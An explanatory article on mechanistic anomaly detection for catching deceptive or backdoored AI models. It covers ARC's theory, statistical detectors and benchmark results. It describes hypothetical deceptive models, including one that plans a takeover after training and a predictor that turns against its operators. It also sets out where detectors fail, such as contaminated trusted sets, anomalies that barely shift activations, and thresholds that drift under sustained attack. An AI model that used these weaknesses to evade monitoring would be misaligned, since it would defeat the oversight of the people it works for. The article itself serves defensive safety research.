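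Even a perfect estimator would need a suitable input distribution $D$. Matolcsi expects it to be very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample is a realistic input and on which the model might misbehave, especially when nobody knows of a specific input that would make it misbehave. A deceptive model could also misbehave only after seeing a signal that would be astronomically unlikely under any such distribution, such as the prime factors of a particular huge number.

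## What does it mean for a model to act for an unusual reason?

An anomaly detector has to separate cases in which a model gives the same kind of output for different reasons. The basic formulation comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022. It starts with a function $f$ that combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that a camera will show a diamond. On the trusted set, $f(x)$ varies around its mean, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

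$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the normal reasons account for, where the normal reasons are those that explain how $f$ varies on the trusted set. For example, suppose that $f$ averages 0.2 on trusted inputs and equals 1 on $x^*$. The deviation is 0.8, and if the normal reasons account for only 0.05 of it, then something else produced most of the result.

### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's standard example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Someone who sees only the predicted images can't tell whether the diamond will still be there or a thief will have tampered with the cameras, although the model may represent the difference internally. Eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in Christiano's title, is the problem of extracting this hidden information.

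A diamond's appearance on camera is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels must have the right values, the cameras must show consistent views of one object, and the object must stay the same from frame to frame. In one sense the model predicts this pattern because its training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds stay put. ARC wants an explanation of how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce the pattern, without reference to training.

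If the model simulates physics, the normal explanation might be that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so the light it reflects barely changes between frames. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the images stay the same, but only because the thief designed the fake to match, so the normal explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that it wouldn't apply even if the fake were a perfect replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

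ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond without breaking the normal explanation, and suggests that an action that didn't break it could count as not stealing. That suggestion makes the claim true partly by definition. Harmless actions might still break the explanation, which is a separate problem.

*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes a similar deception in an OpenAI experiment. Researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

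### A circuit with two ways to accept

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example small enough to analyze completely. A circuit takes three positive integers and accepts them, by outputting 1, if

$$\max(a, b) = \max(b, c).$$

This happens whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$, because both sides then equal $b$. It also happens whenever $a = c$. If someone draws each number at random from 1 to 1,000, $b$ is at least as large as the other two about a third of the time. About once in 2,000 draws, $b$ is smaller than both and the circuit accepts only because $a = c$.

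An ideal version of the heuristic estimator $G$ receives the circuit, an input and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess of the output. Here the set contains only $\pi$, a proof that the circuit accepts when $b$ is at least as large as both $a$ and $c$.

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | Actual output | Estimate from $\pi$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 9, 5) | 1 | 1 | Accepted for the usual reason |
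| (7, 2, 7) | 1 | Near 0 | Accepted for an unusual reason |
| (7, 2, 5) | 0 | Near 0 | Not accepted |

An estimator that computed both maxima would get (7, 2, 7) right, but it would be useless for this purpose because both kinds of acceptance would look the same. $G$ has to use only what follows from the arguments it receives. In their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues require an estimator to return 2 for the expression 2, but do not require it to return 4 for the expression $2 \cdot 2$.

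Their definition of a mechanistic anomaly takes the same form for a neural network $M$. Let $L(x, M(x))$ be the network's loss on an input, where a low loss means good performance, and let $D$ be the distribution it was trained on. Suppose that a set of arguments $\Pi$ explains why the average loss is low, so that $G(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x, M(x))] \mid \Pi)$ is also low. Then $x^*$ is a mechanistic anomaly if

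$$L(x^*, M(x^*)) \text{ is low, but } G(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \Pi) \text{ is high.}$$

Given no arguments, $G$ should treat $M$ as a network with random weights and estimate a high loss. Arguments that identify real structure in $M$ lower the estimate for the inputs they cover.

### Several reasons at once

A large network probably has many normal reasons for a behavior. Some bad ones may also have a small probability on the trusted data, so a full explanation would include them too. ARC's test doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad, only to put a limit on how common they are. In the simplest case, the behavior has $N$ possible reasons that never overlap, with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$. The test works as follows:

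1. Choose a bound $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons.
2. Keep every set of reasons $S$ that explains at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behavior, meaning that $\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1 - \varepsilon)(p_1 + \cdots + p_N)$. ARC calls these sets "plausibly good", since any of them might be the complete set of good reasons.
3. Flag a new input if at least one of these sets fails to explain the behavior on it.

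Suppose that in 60% of cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it, in 39.5% because the lock stops a thief, and in 0.5% because someone has tampered with the cameras. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, so that a set of reasons must explain at least 99% of cases.

| Set of reasons | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, lock, tampering | 100% | Yes |
| No attempt, lock | 99.5% | Yes |
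| No attempt, tampering | 60.5% | No |
| Lock, tampering | 40% | No |

A single reason explains at most 60%, so only the top two sets qualify. The test flags a new input if tampering makes the diamond appear safe, because the set without tampering can't explain it. An input where the lock stopped a thief passes, since both sets explain the result. When reasons don't overlap, the test flags a reason exactly when its share is $\varepsilon$ or less.

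Mark Xu of ARC described the same idea in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Leaving out a mechanism might reduce an explanation's power by one part in a thousand on the training data, but eliminate it entirely on one particular input. Xu treats this mismatch as the warning sign of an anomaly.

The test doesn't depend on what the reasons mean. Suppose the reason that accounts for 0.5% of cases is that an alarm scares the thief away. The calculation is the same, so the test flags every case in which the alarm saves the diamond. This produces a false positive in one of every 200 cases where the diamond appears safe. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1% would fix this, since a set of reasons that omits the alarm would no longer explain enough cases. But developers would then have to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for less than 0.1% of cases.

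False alarms can also add up. If a behavior has 100 equally common harmless reasons and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, any one of them can be missing from a plausibly good set, so the test flags every input. ARC gives the extreme case of a billion equally important reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, and considers the problem manageable. One remedy is to make $\varepsilon$ smaller. Another is to have the AI produce a range of plans that succeed for roughly the normal mix of reasons. A plausibly good set leaves out at most $\varepsilon$ of that mix, so it would explain nearly all of the plans taken together.

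Xu also described a simpler scheme for new inputs from the same distribution as the trusted ones. The detector lists every mechanism seen in training and flags anything else. With a million trusted inputs, Xu expected a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because a more common mechanism would already have appeared. This estimate is reasonable for any single mechanism, but it can be far too low for all of them together. If there were a million equally common harmless mechanisms, about 37% of them would not appear in a million random trusted inputs, so the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs. With ten million trusted inputs, it would flag less than 0.01%.

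### When does a reason count as new?

Filan raised the case of a model that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. If training ends on day 40, the model has run the same check every day of training, so it isn't obvious that anything new happens on day 50. Xu replied that any explanation of the model's good behavior in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. The explanation no longer holds on day 50, because the check gives a different result.

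ARC hopes to catch deceptive alignment in a similar way. Christiano describes a video predictor that secretly wants to produce paperclips. In training it decides that accurate predictions will help it survive, so its outputs vary only with its beliefs about the videos. After deployment it starts giving false answers to help a robot rebellion, and its outputs also vary with its strategy, even though both behaviors use the same parts of the network.

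One could also describe this predictor as doing what best serves its aims in both periods. Filan raised a version of this objection, arguing that a description of "the same reasoning" broad enough to cover a person learning a new board game may also cover a model that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called the objection extremely valid and admitted not really knowing what "mechanism" means.

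The ε test has the same problem, because its result depends on how the explanation divides the reasons. Suppose someone splits "no attempt" and "lock" into 60 reasons each, according to the minute of the hour. Each piece of "no attempt" now has a share of 1%, and each piece of "lock" about 0.66%. Any one piece can be missing from a plausibly good set, so the test flags every input. Merging reasons causes the opposite error. If the explanation combines "no attempt" and "tampering" into "the cameras show a diamond", every plausibly good set must include the combined reason, so the test doesn't flag tampering.

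Real explanations are also unlikely to be lists of non-overlapping reasons. For the general case, ARC proposes to find an explanation $\pi$ of the behavior on the trusted set and consider its sub-explanations, each of which keeps only some of the mechanisms in $\pi$. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behavior on the trusted set. The test then finds the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the least of the behavior on $x^*$. If it explains little, the test treats that as a sign that the model acted for an abnormal reason on $x^*$.

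This works only if the choice of sub-explanations is restricted. ARC says that choosing one should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject cases arbitrarily. An arbitrary classifier could make any input $x^*$ look abnormal by rejecting it and accepting every trusted input. The explanation therefore needs parts that correspond to how the model works, and there must be a way to estimate the model's behavior on a single input with some of those parts removed.

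### Explaining without proving

A formal proof would be the most reliable kind of explanation, but Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior in question. Suppose one neuron in an image model detects curves and passes its signal to another. To prove how the signal affects the second neuron, one would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels it. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until someone points one out.

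The general form of this assumption is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make precise. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

One example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes $x$ and $x + 2$, below some large number $N$. A random number in this range is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Treating the two numbers as independent gives a probability of about $1/\ln^2 N$ that both are prime, which predicts about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs. But if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x + 2$ is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, this and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

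A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same starting assumption predicts about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes $x$ and $x + 1$. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. We can therefore be confident in a heuristic explanation only after a thorough search for structure.

The looser standard can give more accurate estimates. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. ARC analyzed the same model with a heuristic explanation, approximating the error terms that the proofs had to bound, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

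ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to specify the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, the same as for 256 coin flips that all land heads. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total to $1 + 256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 107 bits. A full explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

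An explanation can fit the trusted set perfectly and still be bad for anomaly detection. For example, a table of every trusted input and its output wouldn't explain any new inputs, so a detector that relied on it would flag all of them. Surprise accounting favors an explanation based on how the model generalizes if that explanation has lower total surprise.

### The missing estimator

Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a good general estimator should have, and knew of no estimator that had them all. For circuits, Neyman later found an efficient algorithm with two of the properties, linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the two estimates made with one input bit set to 0 and to 1. Respect for proofs means that the estimate satisfies any bound for which the algorithm receives a proof.

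However, Neyman also proved that an efficient estimator with both properties cannot always keep its estimated probabilities between 0 and 1, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which most experts believe is false. The argument uses random logic puzzles like those in ARC's $(7/8)^{100}$ example. Given a modest number of short proofs, the estimator would have to give the correct value for every proposed solution. By linearity, its estimate for a puzzle would then give the exact number of solutions, which is infeasible to compute in general. An estimator might therefore have to return a probability of, say, $-0.2$. This may not matter for a detector that only needs to distinguish high estimates from low ones.

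Christiano and colleagues looked for a further property to define a reasonable estimator, based on the principle that it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. They found none of their formal versions satisfactory. They also raised the problem of cherry-picked arguments. If an argument adds up only the positive terms of a long sum, it isn't clear whether the estimator should accept the result or detect the omission.

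A more basic objection appears in a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The critic thinks independence assumptions are worth studying but sees little evidence that they are the right foundation for explaining neural networks. For example, ARC had no proposal for which independence assumptions would describe the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image model. An ARC researcher said this was probably the best critique of the agenda so far and agreed that ARC had focused too much on one formalization.

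Even with a good definition of an explanation, researchers would still need a way to find one. Neyman notes that finding explanations is in general as hard as finding mathematical proofs, so the hope is to build the explanation during training. In 2022 ARC thought there was a good chance that this step would be impossible.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines a shared mechanism without heuristic explanations. It keeps the trusted set but compares inputs by how much the model's behavior on them depends on the same weights. It measures this dependence with influence functions, which estimate how counting one example more heavily in training would change the model's behavior on another.

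## How is an anomaly score computed from a model's internals?

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC's ideal detector would need for a large network, so working detectors use statistics instead. They measure the model's internals on trusted inputs and flag a new input if its measurements look out of place. Most of them follow the same steps:

1. Collect a trusted set.
2. Choose the features, which are the internal measurements to record for each input.
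3. Fit a description of the features' normal values.
4. Score each new input by how badly it fits the description.
5. Choose a threshold and flag every input that scores above it.

### What to trust and what to measure

A correct answer isn't enough to put an input in the trusted set, because the model might have reached it by the mechanism the detector is supposed to catch. The detector treats any mechanism that operates on the trusted set as normal. In a test reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, mixing 5% of backdoored images into the trusted set lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.997 to 0.878, while adding images with a different trigger made no difference.

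Developers can often verify only the answers to easy questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this problem with models that answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. The researchers fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Such a detector may flag Alice's hard questions just because they are hard.

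The simplest features are the activations themselves, usually from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer updates in turn. Recording them takes little compute but doesn't show which ones affected the answer. EleutherAI, the research group that made the quirky models, points out that such a model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers on every prompt and choose between them at the end. Most of its activations could then look the same whichever name is in the prompt.

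Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, at each layer to predict the answers to Alice's easy questions. They used the probes' outputs as the features, which reduces each layer's thousands of activations to one number related to the answer. The detector will miss an anomaly that doesn't change these numbers, or that changes them only in ways that Alice's questions also do.

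Attributions estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. Johnston and colleagues calculated them for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Let $a$ be a head's output, $\bar a$ its average output, and $g$ the gap between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". Replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ would change the gap by approximately

$$\Delta g \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}.$$

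Using attributions is closer to the ideal than recording activations, because a mechanism is defined by what causes the output. If a quirky model did compute both answers, the part that computes Alice's answer would affect the output only on Alice's prompts, and the attributions could reveal the difference.

But the formula is a linear approximation that considers one head at a time, so it can miss cases where one head makes up for the loss of another. It also covers only attention heads, so it can't find a connection between MLP blocks, the other main component of a transformer layer. When EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, much of the switch in behavior seemed to run through a connection between two MLP blocks.

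Johnston and colleagues tried several other features. "Probe shift" estimates how much an intervention in the network would reduce a probe's accuracy at predicting the model's output. They also trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and measured how much an answer changed when they reworded the prompt to suggest that one answer was no. The last two don't need a description of normal because their raw output is the score, but they detect only the kind of anomaly that their designer had in mind.

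### The Mahalanobis distance

The most common way to describe normal features is with a Gaussian distribution, and the matching score is the Mahalanobis distance. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a mature technique for detecting unusual and adversarial inputs from a model's intermediate features. If the trusted features have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then a new feature vector $x$ has the score

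$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it measures the distance in each direction relative to how much the trusted inputs vary in that direction.

Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_M(x)^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

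The point $(2, 2)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{0.8/0.19}$, or about 2.1, while $(2, -2)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{15.2/0.19}$, or about 8.9. Every coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean, so checking one feature at a time wouldn't distinguish the points. The engineering assistant's features might track the load on a beam and the strength of the beam it specifies. Then $(2, 2)$ would be a heavy load with a strong beam, and $(2, -2)$ would be a heavy load with a dangerously weak one.

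Real feature vectors are much longer. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations, so $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. If the trusted set has only a few hundred inputs, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be used.

The other problem is that ordinary variation adds up across features. With 4,096 Gaussian features, the squared distance of a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The weak beam would add about 80, so an anomaly that was obvious with two features would hardly stand out. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore miss an anomaly that affects only a few directions.

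Detectors deal with these problems by simplifying the description of normal. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, needed only 200 trusted examples because they ignored correlations within each layer. Their features are the changes in activations from one layer to the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, at the last token of the prompt. They expect these changes to be smooth in normal use and to jump when something like a trigger or a jailbreak redirects the model. Each layer gets the score

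$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert,$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in $\delta_\ell$ on the trusted set. This gives 32 scores for Llama-3-8B. They then put the layer scores on a common scale and compute a full Mahalanobis distance from them. Even for 32 numbers, 200 examples give an unstable covariance matrix, so they use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix.

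Because the detector uses every layer, nobody has to guess where an anomaly will appear. Min and colleagues found preliminary evidence that jailbreaks cause their largest jumps in early layers and backdoors in later ones. But the detector can't use correlations within a layer, so in the two-feature example, $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ would both score 2.8.

### Other descriptions of normal

A single Gaussian can describe normal behavior poorly. Suppose the trusted inputs form two groups, one where a feature is near $-5$ and one where it is near 5. The mean is 0, so an input with a value of 0 gets the lowest possible score, even though no trusted input resembles it.

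The local outlier factor avoids this mistake. It stores all the trusted examples and compares their density around the new input with their density around that input's nearest neighbors. An input at 0 is far from both groups and gets a high score. The method will still miss an anomaly whose features fall inside one of the groups.

Johnston and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One of their scores counts the active entries that were never active on the trusted set. The entries that were active there serve as a crude version of Xu's list of known mechanisms. This score would miss a new combination of familiar entries. For example, if "heavy load" and "weak beam" had each appeared separately in the trusted set, an input that activated both would not raise the count.

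Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across many tasks and layers and concluded that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the dictionary count. EleutherAI also tried transforming the activations with a normalizing flow, a learned function that reshapes complicated data into a simple distribution, but the Mahalanobis distance performed almost exactly as it had on the raw activations.

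All of these detectors seem to work only when the anomaly shifts the average activations. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between the average activations on Alice's and Bob's prompts, as a fraction of the total variance. No detector did well when this fraction was below 0.01. They would probably all miss a change of mechanism that barely shifted the averages.

Attributions provide a somewhat different signal from activations. The performance of the local outlier factor on attributions correlated at only 0.60 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The attribution-based method was worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance when the activation-based method didn't. Simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the results.

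### Choosing the threshold

Developers can use the trusted set to choose a threshold for an acceptable false alarm rate. Min and colleagues chose a rate of 10%. They left out each of the 200 trusted examples in turn, refitted the covariance matrix of layer scores to the other 199, and scored the example they had left out. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores. They left each example out because it would look more normal if it had been used to fit the matrix.

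In the backdoor tests, the actual false alarm rate was 12 to 16%. When an input's anomaly score exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message before the model writes anything. The check slows the model by less than 0.1%, but it examines only the prompt, so it could miss an anomaly that begins partway through the answer.

A threshold chosen this way is reliable only while new inputs resemble the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the trusted questions are easy and the new ones are hard. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* suggests adjusting the threshold according to recent scores. This would help if users gradually began asking harder questions, but a sustained attack would also shift the threshold.

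### Scoring a batch of inputs together

Developers who can wait for a batch of new inputs can look for ones that are unusual in the same way, without knowing beforehand which are anomalous. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods that evaluate whole batches perform better.

The best of these methods, the quantum entropy score, rescales the batch using the transformation that gives a set of normal inputs variance 1 in every direction. An input's score then combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along the direction where the batch's variance most exceeds 1.

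To see why this helps, suppose there are 100 features and a batch of 10,000 inputs, of which 10% are anomalous. Each anomaly moves the features by three standard deviations in the same direction. For a single input, this adds 9 to a squared distance that averages 100 and has a standard deviation of 14, so the anomaly is hard to detect. But across the batch, the anomalies raise the variance in that direction from 1 to $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 9 = 1.81$, well above what chance would produce. Once the detector has found this direction, it can ignore the other 99 and score inputs along it, where the normal and anomalous groups are three standard deviations apart.

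Johnston and colleagues also tried fitting one Gaussian to the trusted set and another to the batch, then comparing how likely each input is under the two. Another version repeatedly reassigns the inputs between the two Gaussians and refits them.

EleutherAI notes that a batch may not help if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, since each anomaly could then be the only one of its kind. Harmless differences can also produce extra variance. When EleutherAI plotted one model's activations on questions about city populations, the main direction of variation separated Alice from Bob, but the second largely separated easy questions from hard ones. Without labels, a detector could mistake difficulty for an anomaly.

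A detector that waits for a batch may also miss the first bad output until after it has done damage. Johnston and colleagues compare batch detection to gradually improving a filter as examples of bad behavior accumulate. To catch such behavior the first time it appears, a detector must be able to score one input at a time.

### Scoring by shared dependence on weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* checks whether a model's outputs on different inputs depend on the same weights, rather than examining activations. For example, an image classifier might label an ordinary photo "airplane" because it detects wings, and a backdoored photo "airplane" because it detects a checkerboard pattern. Damaging the wing detector would increase the loss on all the ordinary airplane photos but have little effect on the loss on the backdoored one.

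Influence functions put a number on this. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on trusted input $i$ when the model has weights $w$, and let $\ell_x(w)$ be the loss on the new input. Since there is no correct label for the new input, $\ell_x$ measures how far the model departs from its own original output. If $w^*$ are the trained weights, the classical influence is

$$-\nabla \ell_x(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*),$$

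where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a network with two billion weights, $H$ would have $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries, and for neural networks it generally has no inverse.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces this formula with a covariance. The idea is to change the weights slightly at random, many times, and see whether the two losses rise and fall together. The anomaly detector does this as follows:

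1. Divide the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Start at $w^*$ and take a long series of small steps through the space of weights. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on the sampling set, a pull back toward $w^*$ and some random noise.
3. After each step, record the loss on every reference input and on the new input.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each reference input, and average the results.

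With $B$ a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ sampling inputs, $L_B$ its total loss and $\eta_t$ standard Gaussian noise, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\beta$ controls how strongly the steps favor a low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to the trained weights. For a reference set of $N$ inputs, the score is

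$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_x(w)\big),$$

and a low score signals an anomaly. For example, suppose that a reference input has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four sets of weights. A new input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 5, 1, 1 and 5 has a correlation of 0.

The detector uses correlation rather than covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary a lot, which can inflate a covariance. An alternative is the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalizes differences in size and would give the first new input 0.4 instead of 1.

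The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a hidden mechanism must avoid interfering with normal performance, so it should depend mostly on "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted inputs. Normal behavior depends more on "sharp" directions, so the mechanism and normal behavior should have little influence on each other. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 90% of the squared gradient for normal inputs lay in 208 directions, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The paper's condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1. In this network it was 1.15, a thin margin, and nobody has checked the argument's assumptions on a large model.

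The method is slow because it must run the model on every reference input and every new input after each step. On one H100 GPU with 1,000 steps, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 939 inputs that shared a single series of steps. A request that arrived alone would have to wait for a whole series, unless the operator had saved the weights from an earlier one. Detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. An image classifier needed only about 250 steps for nearly the same performance, so using fewer steps may reduce the time.

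The paper proposes first running an activation-based detector that uses little compute, with a low threshold, and then running the compute-heavy detector only on the inputs the first one flags. This would make the amount of compute manageable, but the second detector could never catch an anomaly that the first one missed.

This score comes closest of these to comparing mechanisms, because it measures what the model's behavior depends on. But it still averages the comparison into a single number, which can make inputs that use normal but uncommon mechanisms look anomalous. Suppose that 95 of 100 reference inputs use one mechanism and 5 use another, with a correlation of 1 within each group and 0 between them. A new input that uses the less common mechanism scores only 0.05, barely more than the 0 an anomaly would score. For image classifiers, the paper reduces this problem by averaging the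 correlations within each class and taking the highest average, but this helps only when mechanisms correspond to classes.

The score could also miss a harmful mechanism that uses the same weights as normal behavior. In Christiano's example of a paperclip-seeking video predictor, changing the weights it uses to plan would affect its behavior both before and after it turns against its operators, so the correlation could stay high.

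## How well do anomaly detectors do on benchmarks?

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need inputs for which they already know whether the model used an unusual mechanism. They usually get such inputs by training the mechanism into the model. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists what such a test needs: a model, trusted inputs on which its behavior counts as normal, and untrusted inputs that include both normal and anomalous cases. The detector may use the trusted inputs, and sometimes the untrusted ones, but not the labels that identify the anomalies, which researchers keep for scoring the detector.

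Nobody has an agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, so each benchmark depends on its designers' judgment about which inputs should count.

### The original quirky models

The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues answer correctly for Alice and follow an unreliable rule for Bob. Each of the 12 sets of two-answer questions has its own rule. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich, and he calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. These rules often give the right answer, so the test includes cases where the model is right for the wrong reason. Tokyo, for example, is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich.

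Mallen and colleagues created 96 quirky models by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each question set separately. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance on probe outputs. They fitted it to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of both characters' questions.

The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 question sets, and at least 0.994 on eight of them. It scored lower on state and provincial capitals (0.88), science questions (0.83) and book authors (0.79), where fine-tuning had made little difference to how the models answered for Bob. The researchers left out the twelfth set, on city populations, because all of its easy questions had the same answer.

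EleutherAI later pointed out a weakness in these scores. A detector could get a perfect score just by distinguishing prompts that contain "Alice" from prompts that contain "Bob". Although the detector isn't given the prompt, it could get the name from the model's activations, which may encode the name whether or not it affects the model's answer.

Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used 12 new names of each kind. With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance on activations, this change made detection easier only on modular addition, and the score fell a lot on many of the other question sets.

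### Two models and ten tasks

Johnston and colleagues ran the harder test on Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC for two of their detectors, with scores combined across layers. The local outlier factor on activations scores each input separately, while the quantum entropy score uses the whole batch of test inputs. An asterisk marks a task on which the model hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

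| Task | Mistral, one at a time | Llama, one at a time | Mistral, batch | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | – | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
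| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.583* | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Imply or contradict | 0.513 | 0.558* | 0.814 | 0.571* |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* | 0.637 | 0.386* |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic tasks. On the other tasks, their scores ranged from perfect to worse than guessing. None of the detectors worked on every model and task. With Mistral, for instance, using attributions instead of activations raised the local outlier factor's AUROC from 0.513 to 0.957 on "imply or contradict" questions but lowered it from 0.658 to 0.432 on sentiment questions.

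Llama's averages are low partly because the three tasks with asterisks had little or no unusual behavior to detect. Leaving them out raises its one-at-a-time average from 0.762 to 0.843. But detection was still harder on Llama than on Mistral. Across populations, sentiment and the four arithmetic tasks with results for both models, the average is 0.831 for Llama and 0.939 for Mistral. Most of this gap comes from populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned Bob's rule but the detector missed it.

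EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then made further work on anomaly detection a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and earlier work on unusual requests found that detection got easier with more capable models.

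The detectors did about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would give the same answer. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.841 when the answers would match and 0.807 when they would differ. This is encouraging because checking the answers could never reveal that Bob had reached a correct one by a bad rule.

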